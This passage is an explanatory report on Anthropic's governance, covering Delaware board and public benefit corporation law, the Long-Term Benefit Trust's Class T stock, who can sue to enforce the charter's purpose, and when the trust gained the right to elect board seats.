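# Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in practice

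## What Anthropic, its board and its trust are

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of AI models that includes a chatbot and a programming tool, Claude Code. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The offering raised more money than any before it, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

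Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is filed with the state of Delaware and sets the classes of shares and their votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body of up to five people who have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special share that they use to elect directors. Since April 2026, the trust's appointees have made up a majority of the board. How much the trust can do with that majority depends partly on ordinary company law.

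### What a board does, and who can replace it

Like most large American companies, Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board manages the business of every such corporation, or directs the people who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. In practice, boards direct. The directors meet, vote on the largest decisions and choose the senior executives, most importantly the chief executive. Those executives hire and manage everyone else. A majority of the directors must attend for a meeting to be valid, and a majority of those present decides, unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) require more.

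The power to choose a chief executive normally includes the power to dismiss one. OpenAI's board used that power in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman and said he had lost its confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the firing to OpenAI's unusual structure, in which directors owed stockholders no duty to increase profits. That structure may explain why the directors felt free to act against their investors' wishes, but any ordinary company's board can dismiss its chief executive. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for Altman's return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

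Directors answer to the stockholders. They usually serve one-year terms, as the Delaware Court of Chancery noted in *Roven v. Cotter*, though a company can stagger its elections over several years. Between elections, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove a director without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* traces the restatement of this rule to *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 Chancery decision.

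Together, these rules let whoever elects the board replace the chief executive indirectly. For example, a stockholder with 60% of the votes cannot fire the chief executive directly, but if the board refuses to do it, the stockholder can remove the directors and elect others who will. Executives know this, so the power can matter even when nobody uses it.

Delaware law also lets a charter give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Investors in private companies often negotiate for such a seat, and Anthropic created one in 2023 for investors in its Series C and later funding rounds. The trust's power rests on the same provision of Delaware law. Its shares, called Class T stock, carry the right to elect certain directors but otherwise have no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

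### The founders and the stated purpose

Anthropic has seven co-founders, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board. The group left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, or in 2021, according to TIME. WGCU reports that they left because they feared OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president for research and had written most of the document in which OpenAI commits itself to safe development.

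The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The same wording appears in a detailed account of the company's governance from September 2023 and on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and filed the public version on 26 October.

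### Why Anthropic added a trust

Anthropic's argument, set out in the September 2023 account, starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits that a deal between two parties imposes on a third who never agreed to it. Examples include pollution from a factory and systemic risk from banks. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic reasoned that the larger the externalities, the less ordinary corporate governance can be expected to serve people outside the company's contracts. It thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, including national security risks, economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity", but also enormous gains for health and safety. It also thought that law and social norms had not caught up with AI.

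The public benefit corporation was a partial answer. It let directors weigh the public interest when deciding, for example, whether to release a particular AI system. (In 2023 Anthropic described this balancing as something the form permits; its 2026 prospectus describes it as a requirement.) But in Anthropic's words, the form "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders". Stockholders still had the exclusive right to elect, remove and sue directors, so they could remove a board for putting the public first. Companies also often pay directors in shares, which ties their wealth to the stock price.

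Anthropic's remedy was to create what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes for directors and no money at stake. The idea dates from 2021, the company's first year, when the documents for its Series A funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for suitable people and reworked the legal structure with outside lawyers, who also tried to find ways to defeat it. At the close of the Series C round, it amended the charter and issued the Class T stock to the trust, whose share of the board was to grow in stages.

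Anthropic intended the trust for extreme events, not everyday business. It argued that in most decisions commercial success and public benefit support each other, because safety research requires the most advanced models, which are expensive to build. For extreme events, it gave the example that the trust could give the company's leaders an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models against attack by nation states, when they would be tempted to reach the market first. It called the arrangement an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

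Anthropic's diagnosis is sound as company law, but its remedy is narrower. Anthropic had identified election and removal, lawsuits, and pay as the forces that pull directors toward stockholders. Class T stock changes the first for some seats. Stockholders can still sue, and the 2023 account proposed no change to directors' pay. The plan therefore relies on directors listening to whoever put them on the board. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* made that assumption explicit in December 2023, predicting that the trust's directors would owe responsibilities to stockholders but would not easily forget who had nominated them and why. The assumption is plausible, and stockholder elections rest on it too, but no charter can guarantee that directors will behave this way.

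### A trust with a purpose in place of beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, one person hands property to another, the trustee, who must manage it for the good of named beneficiaries. A parent might leave shares with a trustee for a child. If the trustee is careless with them, the child can go to court.

A purpose trust serves a stated goal instead of a beneficiary such as a child. Delaware legislators revised the section of state law on such trusts in August 2025. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, a trust for a declared purpose is valid so long as the purpose is not impossible to attain, even if the purpose is not charitable and no identifiable person benefits. The trustees may apply the trust's property only to its intended use. The revision covers trusts "whenever created", so it applies to the one Anthropic set up in 2023.

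John Morley, a professor at Yale Law School, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at Wilson Sonsini, worked on Anthropic's trust and explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how it uses this form. The trust's property is the Class T stock. Its purpose, they write, mirrors the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with regard for the people it affects. A Delaware trust institution serves as an additional, administrative trustee and is not one of the five who vote. It has narrow powers, meant to keep the trust under Delaware's law and courts. When the lawyers wrote, the Class T shares still carried a very small financial claim, but according to the 2026 prospectus they have no economic rights.

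A trust without beneficiaries needs someone else to enforce the trustees' duties. Under the statute, the trust's terms can appoint this person, called an "enforcer", and if they don't, the Court of Chancery can. Unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, a person may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer only if they have an interest in the trust's purpose beyond that of the general public. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's trust agreement (the contract that sets the trustees' duties) authorises enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough.

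The trust exists because the public has no power over Anthropic's directors, but by the lawyers' account the public has no power over the trustees either. The parties it names as able to sue the trustees are Anthropic, which the trust is supposed to check, and the investors whose influence it is supposed to offset. They could use that power to make lax trustees do their job, or to resist trustees who did it too zealously.

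### From trustees to executives

Directors and trustees are easy to confuse because both bodies have a chair and include eminent outsiders. A director sits on Anthropic's board, votes on the company's business and helps choose its executives. A trustee does none of this, but votes on who some of the directors should be. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive, chairs the trust, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes. Anthropic has announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was joining the board. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, was joining the trust.

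If the trustees believed that the chief executive meant to release a model without adequate tests for catastrophic risk, they could ask the company for information and tell the directors their concerns, but they could not order him to wait. If the directors did nothing, the trustees could vote the Class T share to remove a director they had elected and choose a replacement. The trust has been filling seats since at least 29 May 2024, when it appointed Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

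The new director would then have to persuade colleagues. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders and must use their own judgement, so the trustees could choose someone whose views they trusted but could not dictate how that director voted. The board could act on the release only if a majority agreed. It could then tell the chief executive to delay the release, or dismiss him and appoint a successor who would give the order to the staff.

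Anthropic's board has seven seats, so with everyone present it takes four votes to carry a motion under Delaware's default rule. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, states that the trust elects three directors outright and the other stockholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1% of the vote, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. The prospectus cover allows for this exception by stating that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. Acting alone, the trustees can therefore replace three directors, one short of a majority. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) is less exact,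 reporting that the trust's share elects four directors.

The trustees cannot remove executives either. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)", and that this would stay true once the trust had appointed most of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagreed with the management would have to go to the effort of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee, it described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the trust exercises that check indirectly, by choosing directors.

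Informed people have disagreed about whether Anthropic's governance structure could still lead to a crisis like OpenAI's. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent Thanksgiving 2023 assuring investors and clients that it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought that it could. Israel was right if he meant that the trustees cannot fire anyone. But Hadfield has the stronger argument about the board, because a majority of Anthropic's directors can dismiss its chief executive, as a majority of OpenAI's did, and the trust now has a large part in deciding who those directors are.

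Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director of Anthropic. The other directors can dismiss him as chief executive but cannot remove him from the board. That decision belongs to whoever has the right to fill his seat.

### Timeline, 2021 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic | Financial Express |
| 2021 | Series A investment documents provide for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" | Anthropic |
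| 2023 | Anthropic amends its charter at the close of its Series C round and creates Class T stock | Anthropic |
| September 2023 | Anthropic describes the trust in detail and names the first five trustees | Anthropic |
| 29 May 2024 | The trust appoints Jay Kreps to the board | Longterm Wiki |
| 21 January 2026 | Anthropic announces Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins the board; the trust's appointees become a majority | Anthropic |
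| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Anthropic |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files its prospectus publicly | Anthropic |
| 2 November 2026 | Anthropic files an amended prospectus | The Tech Portal |
| 19 November 2026 | Class A shares begin trading on the Nasdaq | WGCU |

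## The public benefit charter and who can enforce it

Every director of Anthropic has the same legal duty, whether the trust or the other stockholders elected them. Delaware's public benefit corporation statute imposes the duty, and the purpose named in Anthropic's charter defines part of it. Only stockholders can sue over a breach, and until the company listed its shares in November 2026, only very large stockholders could.

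### The purpose clause

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation by amending its corporation law on 1 August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020). Such a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is in Article III: "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes this from a copy obtained from the state.

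Anthropic has changed this wording since it was founded. In the 2021 charter, the AI was to be "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), who reviewed the versions filed with Delaware. "Cultural" and "technological" both appear in the statute's list of examples, so the 2021 wording may simply have followed it. The later version drops those categories and adds a time horizon.

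The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders as such. Anthropic's charter names humanity, about the broadest group a company could choose, which makes its public benefit clause hard to breach. Directors could cite the clause to justify releasing a model early because it might speed up medical research, or holding the same model back because it might help someone build a weapon. The word "responsibly" limits them most, but the clause doesn't define it. The clause also assumes that Anthropic will keep building advanced AI, so it more clearly supports directors who slow that work than directors who would stop it.

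### Three interests and no ranking

Section 365 of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires the board to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. It doesn't rank or weight these interests, so directors may favour stockholders in a particular decision if they have weighed the other two. The Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, carried by La Nación, describes the company as committed to putting the public benefit first, which is more than the statute requires.

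The statute does not define who is materially affected by a company's conduct. For a furniture maker, the group might include workers, suppliers and people who live near the factory. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says Anthropic has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people. If so, the company's conduct could affect everyone alive, and the interests of those affected would largely merge with the public benefit named in its charter.

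In 2023 Anthropic described the balancing of interests as permitted, and in 2026 as required. Both descriptions are in a sense correct, because the law requires directors to balance the interests but lets them decide the result. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account, called this "legal latitude", and Brian Israel, the general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the form provides "a flexibility, not a mandate".

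That freedom matters most when someone offers to buy the company. In the Associated Press report, Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the buyer's likely conduct against the price. Anthropic's board would face the same choice, with higher stakes, if a buyer wanted the company's models without its safeguards.

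### How the law protects directors

Section 365(b) rules out claims by the people the company's public benefit purpose is supposed to help. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. They owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, as in an ordinary company.

The same subsection sets a low bar for decisions that involve the balance. A director meets it if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To be informed, directors must study the relevant material before they vote. For a model release, that might include safety test results and an estimate of the revenue at stake. A director is disinterested if they have no personal stake that could distort the choice, such as ownership of a supplier that would win a contract.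 The last condition is very hard to fail, and a court would let an ordinary bad decision pass.

Under section 365(c), a director's ownership of Anthropic stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest, unless it would also do so in an ordinary company. This helps Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are founders and directors. Without the rule, a plaintiff could argue that every director with shares had a conflict whenever safety cost the company money.

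Section 365(c) also limits directors' financial risk. Delaware allows a charter to free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. It also allows a company to cover the legal costs of directors who acted in good faith. Under both rules, a director who has no conflict but fails to balance the interests has not been disloyal or acted in bad faith, unless the charter says otherwise. That director therefore owes no damages for the failure if the charter contains the usual release.

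Suppose that Anthropic finishes training a model and its safety researchers ask for three more months of tests. Israel told TIME that a company gains from having the best model on the market sooner, but that longer testing gives its researchers more confidence that the model is safe. If the directors study the evidence, stockholders will find it hard to sue them over either choice, whether they lose money because the directors waited or wanted more tests before a release. The statute therefore protects directors who delay a model for safety reasons but does not pressure them to do so.

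### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Under Section 367, plaintiffs in any kind of lawsuit to enforce the balancing duty must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only the lesser of 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million.

Anthropic was still private in May 2026, when a funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Two per cent of that is about $19.3 billion, an approximate figure because such valuations often count shares that a company has yet to issue. Only the largest investors could have assembled a stake that large, and they had the most money depending on Anthropic's growth.

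Anthropic's listing in November changed this. The company sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The closing price valued the outstanding shares at about $1.27 trillion, which implies about 13 billion shares.

| Date | Basis | Value of 2% of the shares | Smallest stake that qualifies |
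| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026, private | $965 billion valuation | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| 19 November 2026, listed | $83 offer price | About $21.7 billion | $2 million (24,097 shares) |
| 19 November 2026, listed | $97.17 closing price | About $25.4 billion | $2 million (20,583 shares) |

The minimum stake fell by a factor of almost 10,000, to about one share in every 635,000. The 2% and $2 million tests are equivalent for a listed company worth $100 million. Above that value, the threshold stays at $2 million however much the company is worth. The rule might exclude all but the main investors in a small listed company, but it excludes hardly any pension fund or university endowment that holds Anthropic stock.

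Smaller holders can also combine their shares. A hundred people with $20,000 each would have exactly the $2 million required, so they would fall short if the share price dropped before they filed.

### From the threshold to a court order

Most suits of this kind would be derivative, meaning that stockholders sue on the company's behalf because the directors, who would normally decide whether to sue, are the defendants. Section 367 leaves the usual conditions for such suits in place, so owning enough stock is not sufficient. The plaintiffs must have owned shares at the time of the decision they complain about, so an advocacy group that bought $2 million of stock after a reckless model release could not bring a derivative suit over that release, though it could over the next one. The plaintiffs must also ask the board to act first, or show why asking would be futile.

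The plaintiffs would then need evidence to overcome section 365(b). It would help to show that the directors never saw the safety results or that one of them had a private interest in an early launch. Arguing only that the directors gave safety too little weight would probably fail, because the statute leaves that judgment to them.

The statute lists no special remedies, so a successful plaintiff would depend on the ordinary powers of the Delaware Court of Chancery. The court could declare that the directors had breached their duty, block a decision the company had not yet carried out, or send the matter back for the board to decide properly. Damages are a poor fit because in a derivative suit they go to the company, and a company that neglected the public to make money may have lost nothing. The plaintiffs' most likely gain is a second decision by the same directors, who could lawfully reach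 the same result with better documentation.

The lower threshold also helps stockholders who think Anthropic's board gave up too much profit for safety, because they must meet the same test under section 367. More people probably bought the stock to make money than to supervise AI development, so the listing may expose directors to more pressure from that side. Section 365(b) would protect directors equally well against that pressure.

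Legislators extended the ownership test to more kinds of suit in 2020. Section 367 was headed "Derivative suits" in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017). The heading in *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) refers to all suits to enforce the balancing requirement, and the present text expressly includes individual actions. A stockholder with only a few shares therefore cannot avoid the test by suing in their own name.

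### Why customers, the public and the trust have no claim

Directors owe customers and members of the public no duty under the benefit provisions, and these groups cannot sue over the balance unless they own enough stock. The statute also does not give the state's attorney general or any other official a separate right to sue. Israel acknowledged to TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way for "the public interest to sue you to enforce that".

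Outsiders can still sue under other laws: a customer for breach of contract, or an injured person for the injury. A coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other AI developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI tested whether a court would hold an AI company to its founding mission, and a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). That verdict is little help in predicting how a court would apply section 365, because OpenAI did not become a public benefit corporation until October 2025, after Musk had sued.

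The trust is a stockholder, but it doesn't own enough stock to sue. It has one Class T share out of roughly 13 billion shares of all kinds. Since that share has no economic rights and the trust cannot sell it, it has no obvious market value to count towards the $2 million. The trustees cannot make up the shortfall by buying shares themselves, because a rule meant to keep them independent bars them from holding any financial stake in Anthropic.

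The company and some long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees under the trust agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, but the trustees have no right to enforce the directors' duty to balance. If the trustees think the board has neglected the public, their remedy is to replace the directors they elect.

### What Anthropic must report

Section 366 requires a benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

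The board therefore sets the standards, is responsible for meeting them and judges whether they have been met. A charter or bylaws can require more, such as annual statements, publication or certification by an outside body, but the statute does not. A company founded in 2021 would have owed its stockholders a first statement by 2023 and a second by 2025. Anthropic was private in both years, and the statute did not require it to publish either one. Now that anyone can buy a share, a statement sent to all stockholders will be public in practice.

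The value of the reporting that section 366 requires will depend on what Anthropic decides to measure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, warns in the Associated Press report that people in Silicon Valley who are convinced their work is good for humanity might not ask the right questions about public benefit or know how to measure it. Some of Anthropic's commitments are easy to check, such as its pledge of at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Whether it has developed AI responsibly is much harder to quantify, and a board could meet section 366 by reporting mainly on what is easy to count.

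A statement could also serve as evidence in a lawsuit. To prove that directors ignored the public benefit, stockholders need to show what the board knew and considered. If the board had set an objective for safety testing and then missed it without explanation, its own statement would help them. A vague statement would give them less evidence, so a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer one.

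### Who could change the purpose

Before 2020, the statute made the purpose hard to remove. Section 363 required a two-thirds vote of stockholders for some changes, including amending or deleting a company's public benefit, according to a guide from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021). The Delaware General Assembly's original act also gave appraisal rights to stockholders who objected when an ordinary company became a public benefit corporation. Appraisal lets a stockholder demand that the company buy their shares for cash, at a value set by a court.

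Legislators removed these rules in 2020, and section 363 now deals only with mergers involving nonprofits. Since then, Delaware's general rule for charter amendments has applied, which requires the board to propose the change and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares to approve it. The reform made it easier for companies to adopt a public benefit, and they can drop one through the same process.

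Anthropic was founded the following year, so the two-thirds rule never protected its purpose. A company can set stricter voting requirements in its own charter, and Anthropic did so for the trust's powers. But by AI Lab Watch's reading of the charter in force in 2024, only the articles on Class T stock and on amendments needed a special vote, and neither contains the purpose clause. On that reading, the trust's powers were harder to change than the company's purpose. AI Lab Watch disclaims legal expertise and found parts of the charter hard to reconcile, so another provision may have protected the purpose clause indirectly.

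Since the listing, the founders have held 50.1% of the general vote. Under Delaware's default rule, that would be enough to approve a new purpose, unless the new charter requires more. But the board would have to propose the change, and the trust's appointees, who hold a majority of its seats, could refuse. That may protect the clause better than any lawsuit. The purpose could also outlast the trust. According to Reuters, Anthropic's structure would require directors to follow the public benefit provisions even if the Class T stock passed to someone not bound by the mission.

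### Whether the duty is worth having

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The prospectus's risk disclosures run to more than 90 pages. They include existential risks to humanity and a warning that the governance structure may make it difficult for voting stockholders to replace directors and managers, according to Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Investors who claim that a company misled them can sue under securities law without meeting the threshold in section 367, but their case is weaker if the prospectus disclosed the risk.

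The Los Angeles Times column compares Anthropic's purpose with "Don't be evil", the motto Google featured when it went public in 2004. Seven years later, the Federal Trade Commission charged Google with deceiving consumers about their privacy. The comparison is fair as a warning about good intentions, but Google's motto bound nobody, as the Associated Press points out. Anthropic's directors have a statutory duty that some stockholders can sue to enforce.

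Two former OpenAI directors doubt that such duties are enough. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to fire Sam Altman, argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies cannot be left to police themselves and that governments should take an active role. In a passage quoted by TIME, they predicted that self-regulation would prove "unenforceable" without outside supervision because the profits at stake are so large. Their concern applies to section 367, since it leaves enforcement to the company's owners.

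Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, are sceptical for another reason. Their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, examines companies that let guardians of a mission override investors. Of the three that Fortune counts, one ended in failure, another has already had a crisis and the third is Anthropic. Three cases are too few to show the idea cannot work. But Fried also argues that OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation did not solve the underlying problem, which suggests he would expect little from the form at Anthropic either.

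Anthropic has a partial answer, because it never claimed the public benefit form was sufficient and created the trust to make up for its limits. Gadinis also expects the public to get much more information from a listed company, because many more people will ask questions and the company will want investors to trust it. He thinks the need for investors' trust could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure.

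There is little experience to draw on. The Associated Press names several listed public benefit corporations, including the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. All are far smaller than Anthropic, and none faces a comparable conflict between its returns and public safety. Kreps expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The Los Angeles Times puts Anthropic's commitments for chips and data centres at roughly $500 billion, much of it due whether or not Anthropic uses what it has ordered. If the board held back a model for a year, the company would still have to make those payments. Section 365 would protect the directors whether they accepted the resulting loss or decided that the company could not afford it.

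## How the trust acquired the right to elect directors

All of Anthropic's directors owe the same duty to balance, so the trust's influence depends on how many of them it can choose. Anthropic gave it that power in stages, starting with one seat on a board of five. According to the best evidence, the trust gained the right to fill a second seat in July 2024 and a third, which made a majority, in November 2024. It was slow to use these rights.

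### What the Class T stock carries

Anthropic raised about $446 million in its Series C funding round, announced on 24 May 2023, according to Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a profile from a vendor of private-company data. When the round closed, Anthropic created the Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. The stock carries the right to elect and remove a set number of directors. No other shares count in those elections, so the trust's power doesn't depend on how many shares it holds.

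This protects the trust from dilution. Ordinary investors' share of the vote shrinks whenever a company sells new shares. According to Notice's figures, Anthropic had issued about 176 million preferred shares (the kind that investors in private companies usually buy) before its next round, Series D, and issued about 185 million more in that round. An investor who held 10% of the preferred stock and bought no more would have ended up with less than 5%, while the trust's seats stayed the same.

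The trust cannot vote on matters put to stockholders generally, such as a merger. Passages published by AI Lab Watch show that the charter in force in 2024 also excluded any Class T votes from the count when other stockholders tried to override the trust.

The stock was also never meant to be worth money. Notice lists 1,000 Class T shares at the end of 2024, beside about 760 million shares of other common stock. Investors paid about $30 for most Series D shares, so the trust's whole holding would have been worth about $30,000 if its shares had carried the same financial rights. It was worth less because its economic rights were limited, and by the end of 2024 it had none. A valuable holding would have given the trustees something to protect besides the mission, even if they could not spend the proceeds.

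AI Lab Watch read the 2024 charter to mean that the Class T stock lasts indefinitely unless the trust chooses to convert it. That reading implied that Anthropic could never disempower the trust while the stock existed, which is hard to reconcile with the charter's override provisions. AI Lab Watch called this interpretation "crazy" and suspected that it had misunderstood the clause.

### The phase-in rule

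Anthropic said in 2023 that the number of directors the trust could elect would depend on dates and funding milestones, and that the trust would in any case elect a majority of the board within four years. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who worked on the trust, said it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay. It wanted time to correct an experimental structure before the trust had full power. It also assumed that a young company works best when it has to consult few people, and that checks matter more as the company grows and affects more people.

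The charter calls the start of the last stage the "Final Phase-In Date". A reader who commented on AI Lab Watch's post quoted the definition. The date is the earlier of two:

- the close of business on 24 May 2027
- eight months after the board determines that Anthropic has reached $6 billion in "Total Funds Raised"

The first of these puts the four-year promise in legal form, since it falls exactly four years after Anthropic announced the Series C round. The second could only bring the majority sooner. Notice lists 30 March 2023 as the Series C closing date, but the charter's deadline suggests that Anthropic counted from the announcement in May.

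Money is a rough proxy for the effects on society that Anthropic had in mind. A developer with $6 billion can train larger models than one with $600 million, and will probably have more customers. But the rule doesn't depend on what the models can do, so the trust would have gained its majority on the same day whether Anthropic's systems had become dangerous or had stopped improving.

The wording also left the start of the eight months to the board, because the directors first had to determine that the company had raised the money. Until the last stage, most directors would be people the trust had not chosen, so a reluctant board could have delayed that determination. The fixed deadline limited how much it could gain by delaying.

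### When each right arose

AI Lab Watch reported in June 2024 that the trust would be able to elect two of five directors in July and three in November. It treated those months as known, but they cannot have come from the definition alone, because the definition gives a formula for the last stage rather than a month. The months therefore need checking against Anthropic's funding.

Notice lists these rounds up to December 2024. The running totals are calculated from its figures.

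| Round | Announced | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A | 31 May 2021 | $124.6 million | $124.6 million |
| Series B | 29 April 2022 | $981.5 million | $1,106.1 million |
| Series C | 24 May 2023 | $446.3 million | $1,552.4 million |
| Series D | 28 March 2024 | $5,544.4 million | $7,096.8 million |
| Further funding | 22 November 2024 | $4,000.0 million | $11,096.8 million |

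On these figures, Anthropic passed $6 billion during Series D. The Series B amount looks doubtful because Notice lists the same price per share for Series B and Series C, which were a year apart. The result holds without Series B, since Series A, C and D alone add up to about $6.1 billion.

Eight months after 28 March 2024 is 28 November 2024, which matches the month AI Lab Watch gives. For the last stage to begin in November, the board must have made its determination in March, the month Anthropic announced Series D. Notice also gives 28 January 2024 as the round's closing date. A determination on that day would have started the last stage in late September, so the board probably waited until March.

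The reader who quoted the definition similarly concluded that the trust "probably" had its three seats, because Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. That total is higher than Notice's, and both are far above the $6 billion threshold. But the reader did not account for the eight-month wait. If Anthropic had first reached $6 billion that November, the trust would have had to wait until July 2025.

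TheWrap reported in December 2023 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion, counting large investments that Amazon and Google had announced that autumn. If the board had accepted that figure then, the last stage would have begun by August 2024, not in November. Companies often announce investments before they receive all the money, and the most likely explanation is that the charter's definition of funds raised did not count money that was only promised. The November date is therefore well supported, though proving it would require the board's own record of its determination.

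There is less evidence for the second stage, and it comes mainly from AI Lab Watch's report. July 2024 is four months after March, so the same finding may have started a shorter waiting period for the second seat. The charter could equally have fixed the July date.

The trust first gained the right to elect a director in 2023. AI Lab Watch understood that the trust was to elect a director that September, and an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in December that the trust elected "presently one of five seats". The spokesperson must have meant that the trust had the right to fill one seat, because its first known appointment came in May 2024.

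| Seats the trust could fill | When the right arose | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | By December 2023, probably in September | Good: TheWrap quotes Anthropic |
| 2 of 5 | July 2024 | Fair: reported by AI Lab Watch |
| 3 of 5 | November 2024 | Good: reported by AI Lab Watch and consistent with the funding dates |

The trust therefore gained the right to elect a majority of the board about 18 months after the Series C round, 30 months before the deadline. It appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Its appointees did not become a majority until April 2026, which was still within the four years Anthropic had promised.

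### Who filled the other seats

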